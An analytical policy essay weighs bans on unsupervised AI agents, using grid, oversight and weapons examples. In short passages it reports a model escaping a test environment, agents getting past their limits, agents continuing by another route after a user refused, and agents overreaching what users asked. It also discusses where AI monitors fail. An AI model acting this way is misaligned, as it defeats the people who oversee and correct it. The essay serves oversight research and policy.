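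Use of these tools is also growing quickly. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues selected 30 widely used general-purpose agents from 95 candidates. They recorded 45 facts about each from public documents and correspondence with developers, but didn't test the agents or study how people use them. They graded autonomy by the user's role, with the same five levels as the Knight Institute essay, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5.

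According to the AI Agent Index website, chat agents work at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser work at levels 4 and 5. Agents for businesses are at level 1 or 2 while a customer designs them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. A company may therefore plan every step of an agent's work and then let it run with almost no supervision. The index includes agents partly because they can work with little oversight, so these levels don't represent all agents.

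Companies also have to make these choices with little information. Thirteen of the 30 agents showed what the researchers call "frontier levels" of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in the index. Some developers may run tests and keep the results private, but a utility can't use unpublished results to decide how much to let an agent do.

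There is less evidence about deployment. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure would include a company that tried an agent for an afternoon as well as one that runs its warehouses with agents, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many agents control anything dangerous.

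### Does vulnerability lead to catastrophe?

Xu and colleagues call the growth of autonomy "arguably inevitable" because it saves labour. Stix and colleagues build a longer argument on the same pressure:

1. AI systems will keep improving, and economic gain and competition will lead people to give them more access in more sensitive settings.
2. Eventually, some AI system will have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or will be able to get it. This is the "state of vulnerability".
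3. A malfunction could then trigger the loss of control, and nobody can guarantee that there will never be one.
4. So society should assume that a loss of control will eventually follow.

The usage data give the first step some support, since people gave Claude Code more freedom as they got used to it, even when the model stayed the same. But companies also tighten limits after failures. Railway made deletions reversible and started work on narrower access keys. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, while OpenAI promised more isolated test environments. These companies could learn from their mistakes because the damage was limited, but if a first failure blacked out a region, tighter limits would come too late to prevent that harm.

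Stix and colleagues describe two routes to the second step. People can create the vulnerability by misjudging an AI system, accepting more risk to get more use out of it, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI system can also get around its limits and gain access nobody intended. PocketOS was a mild example of the first route, and the July incident was a mild example of the second. Neither involved access to anything a country depends on, so they show how society could become vulnerable but not that it already has.

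The weakest step is from the third claim to the fourth, because "malfunction" changes meaning. If it means any fault at all, malfunctions are certain to happen, but almost all of them will be harmless. If it means a fault serious enough to cause a loss of control, the conclusion would follow, but nobody has shown that such a fault is certain to happen.

Suppose each of the 60 grid agents that switch freely malfunctions ten times a year, usually in trivial ways such as misspelling a substation's name. With 600 malfunctions and 0.06 expected catastrophes a year, one malfunction in 10,000 is catastrophic. If engineers stopped the agents from disconnecting more than a small part of the grid, the share might fall to one in a million, even though the agents would malfunction just as often.

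Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb that will explode if anything ignites it. The comparison fits a power grid less well, because the same fault might do nothing in April and start a cascade of failures during an August heatwave. Real incidents don't show how often a malfunction would be catastrophic. Even if none of Cyera's 188 cases was a catastrophe, the rule of three would show only that the share is below about 1.6%, and most of those agents probably had no means of causing a catastrophe.

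Stix and colleagues use the precautionary principle to move from saying that disaster is possible to saying that we should expect it. This is reasonable advice for planning, just as a hospital should plan for a power cut, but it isn't evidence that the disaster will happen, and they don't estimate its probability. They also accept that good safeguards could, in theory, prevent a loss of control for as long as the vulnerability lasts. They call this "perennial suspension" and would try to maintain it with testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can affect, and emergency plans. If that can work, a loss of control is not inevitable.

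Their argument is more persuasive when they consider how the risk changes over time. In the earlier example, the risk of a blackout fell by 30% a year, and the chance of ever having a catastrophe was only about 18%. That assumed the number of agents switching freely stayed at 60. If that number grows by 50% a year while each agent's failure rate falls by 30%, the total risk rises by 5% a year (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), even though each agent is more reliable. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is then about 53%.

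The break-even point is growth of about 43% a year, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. Above that, the total risk rises, and if it rose forever a catastrophe would be practically certain. But the growth has to stop. At 50% a year, the 60 agents would reach all 3,000 grid operators in about ten years, after which the total risk would fall again as agents improved. The chance of ever having a catastrophe would then be about 65%, or higher if utilities also kept giving each agent control of more lines.

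### Finding out what agents can reach

A regulator could test whether people really control agents' permissions by choosing 100 utilities at random and asking their managers what the agent at each one can do. Testers would then use a copy of each utility's network to check every password and connection the agent could find. If they found no unexpected route to the breakers at any of the 100, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of utilities have one. If they found such routes at ten, managers' answers and written permissions would be poor evidence of what agents can do.

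Testing whether agents take power for themselves is harder. Developers would need to report how often their models, with normal safeguards in place, get past the limits on them, and outside evaluators would need to check the results. OpenAI's incident shows that models can do this, but estimating t also requires knowing how many comparable tests had no such incident.

AI companies could also publish more detailed usage data. The most useful figure would be the share of irreversible actions that no person reviewed, broken down by field so that an unreviewed email wouldn't count the same as an unreviewed change to a power station. Anthropic already classifies tool calls by whether they appear reversible and whether a person seems to be involved.

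Stix and colleagues leave open which small failures are warnings of larger ones. A public register could help answer this if it recorded what each agent had permission to do before an incident, a month after it and two years after it. The register would also test the claim about economic pressure. If companies usually restored the old permissions within two years, that would be strong evidence that the pressure outweighs what they learn from failures. If limits tightened after an incident stayed in place, even as agents became more useful, there would be much less reason to think society is bound to become vulnerable.

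## Whether human supervision prevents harm

A ban on unsupervised agents would require a human operator to approve a grid agent's commands to the breakers. This would prevent a blackout only if the operator recognised the bad command and refused it. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, requiring GPT-4o to get a supervisor's permission made its unauthorised strikes rare, but the simulated supervisor never clearly gave permission. Real users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

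### What a reviewer needs

To stop a bad command, an operator needs time to check it, information about its effects, the competence to judge them, the authority to refuse, and a reason to do so.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

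Users also often lack the information they need to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

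Even a clear description of a command may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, disconnecting one of two parallel power lines is harmless if the other is in service but may start a blackout if it isn't, and the command is the same in both cases.

A human supervisor has authority only if a refusal stops the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked software practitioners how they grant permissions. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A grid operator whose manager counts every delay has a similar reason to approve requests.

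### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it more often when the aircraft was harder to identify and when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

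Knowing a little about AI made people more likely to follow it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 19% among people least familiar with AI to a peak of 29% among more familiar people. Reliance levelled off or fell among people with the strongest backgrounds. Some of the advice was correct, so switching wasn't always a mistake, but a short introductory course on AI could plausibly leave operators too trusting.

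Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. As a share of all trials in these rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

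This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the public, and already knew more about AI. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Some of the public may therefore have followed the AI because they couldn't work out the answer themselves.

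The cadets were no better than the other group at accepting correct AI advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. On the grid, an operator making this error would refuse a command that would have relieved an overload. People have died as a result of both kinds of error. In 2003, mistakes by the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

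Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a control room operator approving commands sees the agent's answer first. The operator also works with an agent that is nearly always right, which makes the job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

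### How people review agents

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's *plans*, but comparing the two rates doesn't help much, since people can reject a plan just because they would rather do the job differently.

Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

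Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

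People did better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, purchases and private data. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let 40.3% of those overreaching actions through.

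Yan's study tested unrequested purchases and Anthropic's tested destructive commands, but the frequency of bad actions probably matters too. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to what a grid operator would face.

Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance, such as never allowing the assistant to delete anything. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, mostly by approving them when asked. Fewer requests don't guarantee better review. A utility that wants a firm limit should set it in advance instead of leaving it to whoever is on shift.

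### Twenty actions or a thousand

Suppose one in 10,000 of the grid agent's proposed actions is catastrophic. At a small utility, the agent proposes 20 actions a day. The reviewer, who works an eight-hour shift, has 24 minutes for each and stops 90% of the catastrophic ones. At a large utility, the agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, so a reviewer working the same shift has 29 seconds for each and stops 30% of the catastrophic ones.

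The expected number of catastrophic actions that get through each year is

actions per day × 365 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × share not stopped.

For the small utility, this is 20 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.10 = 0.073 a year, or one in about 14 years. For the large one, it is 1,000 × 365 × 0.0001 × 0.70 = 25.6 a year. The large utility's figure is 350 times as high, mostly because its agent takes 50 times as many actions; its hurried reviewer is only seven times worse per action.

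To compare reviewers fairly, keep the agent at 1,000 actions a day and change only what the reviewer sees. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have effects nobody could undo, and that all the catastrophic ones are among those 20. Software could let the other 980 proceed and send the 20 to the reviewer, who now has time to stop 90% of the bad ones:

| Agent's actions a day | Actions reviewed a day | Bad actions stopped | Catastrophic actions proposed a year | Catastrophic actions that get through a year |
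|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All 20 | 90% | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | All 1,000 | 30% | 36.5 | 25.6 |
| 1,000 | The 20 irreversible ones | 90% | 36.5 | 3.65 |

Reviewing 2% of the actions lets through one-seventh as many catastrophes as reviewing all of them. One in 200 of the actions the reviewer sees is then catastrophic, instead of one in 10,000. Selecting so few may be realistic in some fields, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible.

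The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the software sends a share *s* of the catastrophic actions to the careful reviewer, that reviewer stops 0.9 × *s* of the total, while the hurried reviewer stops 0.3, so selective review is better whenever *s* is more than one-third. But the software must sort actions by their consequences, because an operator who closes a breaker again may still be unable to undo the blackout. It must also consider commands both individually and together.

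The result depends much more on the gap between 90% and 30%. If the rates were 17% and 5%, as in the early and late parts of Anthropic's test, selective review would let through about 30 catastrophes a year and full review about 35. Giving reviewers fewer requests helps little if they still miss most of the dangerous ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When software sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it rated riskiest, that share fell to 42%. No people took part, and the benefit of sending fewer actions follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation therefore shows how checking more actions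 trades off against tiring the reviewer, but not how many actions real operators should send for review.

No utility could accept 3.65 catastrophes a year, so even a careful reviewer can't make this agent fit to control breakers. If only one action in a million were catastrophic, selective review would reduce the figure to 0.0365 a year, or about one every 27 years. That might still be too often for an event that blacks out a region.

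### Green's critique and the problem of blame

Many governments already require people to oversee algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can do this job, when the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. As a result, the policies provide false assurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms.

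We can quantify the second flaw with the grid example, where the hurried reviewer stops 30% of catastrophic actions and misses 70%. If the utility feels safe because of the reviewer and lets the agent take 43% more actions of the same kind, the risk is about the same as with the original workload and no reviewer (1.43 × 0.70 ≈ 1). Any further increase in actions makes the risk higher than that.

Green also worries about who gets blamed. In one of the cases, a man was wrongly arrested in Detroit after facial-recognition software misidentified him, and blame shifted towards the people using the software. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the companies that built and bought the system. A grid operator with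 29 seconds per command could easily end up in this position, because the log would show the operator's name beside the approval, but not the manager who set the workload or the developer who designed the screen.

Supporters of a ban can reply that weak review is still better than none. The hurried reviewer stops about 11 of the 36.5 catastrophic actions a year, preventing many blackouts. Approval also slows the agent down, and a few minutes' delay was enough to expose the false alarm of 1979. It also makes someone accountable for each command, which gives the utility a person to question and perhaps gives that person a reason to be careful.

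The reply about delay holds where delay does no harm, but in some cases, such as cyber defence, it does. The reply about responsibility is weaker. The threat of punishment can make operators read more carefully, but it can't give them the missing readings or more time. The threat would do more good if it applied to the managers who decide how many commands each operator must review.

Green would keep human oversight, because an algorithm would be no safer without it, but would make institutions responsible instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that its reviewers improve the outcome, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Under this proposal, the grid utility would have to prove, before connecting the agent, that its operators catch bad commands, which is much more demanding than requiring someone to click to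 approve them.

### Letting another AI review first

Developers have started to use a second model to check an agent's actions, because software doesn't tire. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) and did equally well in long and short sessions. Anthropic has since made this check, rather than user approval of each action, the default for most individual users and small teams.

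Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. A fast filter that leans towards blocking first decides whether to allow a command. If it blocks the command, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

This version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. On the grid, a similar check might treat a request to relieve an overloaded line as consent to cut power to a hospital.

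A grid check would also need its own readings, preferably from other sensors, because a model that receives only the request and the command can't detect that the agent relied on a stale voltage reading.

Anthropic's figures give little support to the hope that a person will catch whatever the AI misses. The AI missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people stopped 6 of those. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding a person raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both people and the AI.

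For the large utility, shared errors could cancel most of the benefit of a second layer. If the AI check stopped 89% of the 36.5 catastrophic actions and the careful reviewer stopped 90% of the rest, about 0.4 a year would get through. If the reviewer stopped only 5% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did, 3.8 a year would get through, slightly more than with the careful reviewer alone. A third check by another company's model may not help much either, because the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched closely in forecasting.

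If an AI reviews commands first and a person sees only the ones it flags, the person can approve commands that were flagged by mistake but can't catch harmful ones the AI missed. For irreversible actions, the person should review every command, ideally before seeing the AI's verdict.

Other evidence on AI review is less favourable than Anthropic's test. In Yan's study, about 46% of the overreaching actions went through under automatic review, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Cursor, which sells a rival coding agent, checks for cases that its AI reviewer allows on some runs and blocks on others, and says this inconsistency usually means the reviewer's instructions were too vague. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves and says the automatic check is no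 substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

### Making review work, and testing it

For the grid agent, the evidence favours few requests, each showing the predicted effect on the network next to readings the agent didn't supply. The operator should decide what to do before seeing the agent's proposal, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. That is feasible with 24 minutes per action but not with 29 seconds. A refusal should lock the breaker until an engineer releases it, so that the agent can't operate it another way. Managers should not penalise operators for refusals that turn out to be unnecessary.

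*Let the Agent Do It?* finds that transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and suggests showing people only the important actions and any unexpected behaviour. The agent can help by asking when it is unsure, but it won't ask when it is confidently wrong. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

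Nobody has measured how well operators review an agent's commands on a real grid over months, but a field trial could. Researchers would randomly assign control rooms to one of four arrangements: a person reviews every command, a person reviews only irreversible ones, an AI check reviews first and a person then reviews the irreversible ones, or the AI check works alone. They would occasionally plant a realistic dangerous command, which software would intercept before it reached a breaker. They would record how many planted commands each arrangement stopped, how many good commands it refused, and how long the reviews took.

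About 200 planted commands per arrangement would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who stops 90% of them from one who stops 80%. With 20 control rooms per arrangement and one planted command per room each week, that would take ten weeks. But operators who expect a test every week will be more alert than those who may wait years for a real catastrophe, so some rooms should go six months without a planted command and then receive one. The planted commands should also include some that the AI check is known to miss, because the human reviewer is there to catch those.

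If operators still stopped nearly all the planted commands after six quiet months, requiring human approval would clearly be worth the extra staff and delay. If they stopped only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, a ban on unsupervised switching would prevent few blackouts. A regulator who wanted to prevent them would then have to keep the agent away from those breakers altogether, even with a person watching.

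## Whether a ban can be written and enforced

A government could write an enforceable ban on unsupervised agents in a power grid, because an inspector can visit the control room, trace the connections and compare the agent's log with the movements of the breakers. A ban covering weapons would be harder to enforce, because the government would have to police itself and can keep the evidence secret. The European Union, Britain and the United States all have rules on human control of automated decisions, but none of those rules clearly stops a private utility from letting an agent switch its lines without supervision.

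### What a ban has to specify

A ban has to settle whom it binds, which domains and actions it covers, what counts as supervision, what it exempts, how anyone proves a breach and what the penalty is. California's Senate Bill 833 shows how much depends on the answers. It began as a declaration that the legislature intended to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. By July 2025 it had become a requirement for human approval, with a large exception. Here is that version, from the text in CalMatters' *SB 833*, next to a possible rule for the imaginary grid:

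| Element | SB 833, July 2025 | A rule for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | State agencies | Every company with a transmission licence |
| Domain | 16 named sectors, plus anything else vital to the state | Lines of 100 kilovolts or more |
| Actions | Any plan or action the AI proposes | Opening or closing a breaker |
| Supervision | A human monitors in real time and approves in advance | A certified operator approves each movement |
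| Exceptions | Periodic review, if the agency's own staff find approval "substantially disruptive" | Protective relays with limits that engineers chose |
| Proof | The agency's yearly assessment of itself | The agent's log, checked against the breakers' own counters |
| Penalty | None | Fines and loss of the licence |

The exception is the bill's weakest part, because the agencies with the fastest agents could most easily have exempted themselves. An earlier draft exempted only existing systems that a sudden pause would destabilise.

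That draft also required companies and agencies to report AI incidents, with a fine of up to $500 for each week they failed to report, or about $26,000 a year. The bill's author dropped the reporting system, partly because it might conflict with other bills. Dropping it seemed to remove the industry's main objection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Companies had little reason to oppose the rest of the bill, since the approval rule applied only to state agencies.

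The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, six weeks after its approval rule was supposed to start. The bill lapsed when the two-year session ended. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, Governor Newsom did sign another of McNerney's bills, SB 813, which sets up independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. That law may produce better evidence about how models behave, but it doesn't require anyone to approve their actions.

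### A clause for the grid agent

Suppose a legislature writes the grid rule like this:

> The holder of a transmission licence must not let an AI agent open or close a breaker on a line of 100 kilovolts or more unless a certified operator has approved the command. This rule does not apply to protective relays.

A utility could obey every word of the ban and still leave the agent in charge. It could let the agent change the limits at which relays trip. Relays are exempt, and if the agent sets a limit below the current already flowing, the relay will soon open the breaker. The utility could also have its operator start each shift by approving one command, "take all switching steps needed to keep lines within their limits". The agent could then open forty breakers overnight with that one approval.

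A tighter version deals with both tricks:

> The holder of a transmission licence must not let an AI agent cause a breaker on a line of 100 kilovolts or more to open or close, directly or through other equipment, unless a certified operator has had at least five minutes to review the predicted effect and has then approved that movement of that breaker. A relay is exempt while it uses limits that an engineer chose.

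An inspector can check the five-minute rule by counting approvals. An eight-hour shift has room for 96 five-minute reviews, so if the log shows one operator approving 1,000 commands in a shift, more than 900 of the approvals broke the rule. An inspector can't tell from the count whether the operator was paying attention. Checking that would take a test with planted commands, like the one that would measure reviewers in the control room.

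The new wording has a drawback, because an overloaded line sometimes needs a response in less than five minutes. Operators could still switch the line by hand, or the clause could let the agent carry out responses that engineers approved in advance, with a cap on how much power it can cut off.

### Human review in European law

European data protection law has dealt with token human approval for years, though only in decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law.

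A rule against decisions made "solely" by automated means gives companies a reason to add a person who merely signs. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is the decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an operator who approves whatever the grid agent proposes.

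Article 22 would probably cover an agent that disconnects a household over an unpaid bill, but it would not cover one that blacks out a city, because opening a breaker is not a decision about a particular person.

Britain loosened its equivalent through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions about people, provided they tell the person affected and allow them to challenge the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click does not count. But for most decisions, a human now has to step in only afterwards, and only if somebody complains. That can work for a refused loan, which the lender can still grant, but would be useless for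 an irreversible harm.

The EU's AI Act treats AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, "as appropriate and proportionate". This is a much weaker requirement than approving each action. The grid agent could probably switch lines by itself as long as a trained person watched the display and could stop it.

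*Article 14* is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. EU legislators can therefore write a rule that requires approval in advance, but they chose not to write one for infrastructure.

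They have also given companies more time. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The same amendment added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Unsupervised control of infrastructure is not among the act's prohibited practices.

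Once Article 14 applies, regulators will struggle to prove a breach. They can check that a stop button works, but it is harder to check that anyone would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a duty of effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the act focuses on AI providers, although the way a deployer sets up the work can also cause automation bias. For example, a developer could warn about over-reliance in its manual, and the utility could still give each operator 29 seconds per command.

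The fines are large enough to matter if inspectors find breaches. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists fines of €15 million or 3% of global turnover. Suppose a utility saves €3 million a year by having no approval desk. A €15 million fine deters it only if the yearly chance of paying it is above 20%. For a utility with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine is €300 million, so any chance above 1% is enough.

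The guidance on industrial control led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies is closer to the grid clause than any of these laws, because it advises operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, but it isn't binding. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation could make it binding. The corporation already writes mandatory standards, generally for lines of 100 kilovolts or more, and certifies control-room operators. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. Adding the clause to those standards would not require a new agency or a new kind of inspector.

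### Nuclear launch and other weapons

Hardly anyone defends letting an agent launch nuclear weapons, yet US law so far contains only a statement of policy against it. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, in which Congress states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the section to a position that President Biden shared with China's leadership. The section sets no penalty, and it leaves room for AI to shape the warnings and advice a president relies on.

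The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act goes further and would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It does not include a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The act was still a bill on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

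For other weapons, the Pentagon relies on its Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon can waive the directive, though it must now report waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

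Members of Congress have proposed requiring human control by statute, which the Pentagon couldn't rewrite by itself. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would subject intentional lethal force to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a commander who only watches might comply. The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be no time for approval. Its best provision would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for the first five years. A check of that kind exposed the false alarm at NORAD in 1979.

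Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Another bill before the U.S. Congress covers those that can "select and engage" them. A drone that finds targets by itself but waits for a person to fire is autonomous only under Schiff's definition.

Schiff's bill would also make a named commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". A class could contain thousands of strikes, so this provision resembles the operator's overnight signature. Other parts of the bill would be easier to enforce. They would bar a weapon from widening its own targets, area or time limits without human authorisation, and bar a drone that lost contact from choosing new targets. Testers can cut a drone's radio link on a range and watch what it does, but this takes money, and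 Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

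Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

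The appeals court's ruling makes a supplier's refusal a weak substitute for a statute, though the court did not decide whether the military may use autonomous weapons. A company that keeps the power to switch off its model can stop misuse, but the government has persuaded a court that this power is a danger. Other suppliers may decide that it is safer to give it up.

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force yet. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Their draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for wider consultations, with Russia among the three. A treaty without Russia would do little to reassure the countries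 most worried about competing with it. The Geneva group's mandate required it to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

### Which factor each bill would change

Most of the recent US bills on dangerous AI are about building models rather than using them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely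 to pass in a Republican Congress.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and employees who disabled kill switches or logging would face criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*).

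The grid agent could open the wrong breakers without being superintelligent or improving itself. If the new agency approved a model for general use, a utility could still run it unsupervised unless the licence forbade that. Because these bills call for containment and working shutdown controls, they would help most with agents that take control nobody gave them.

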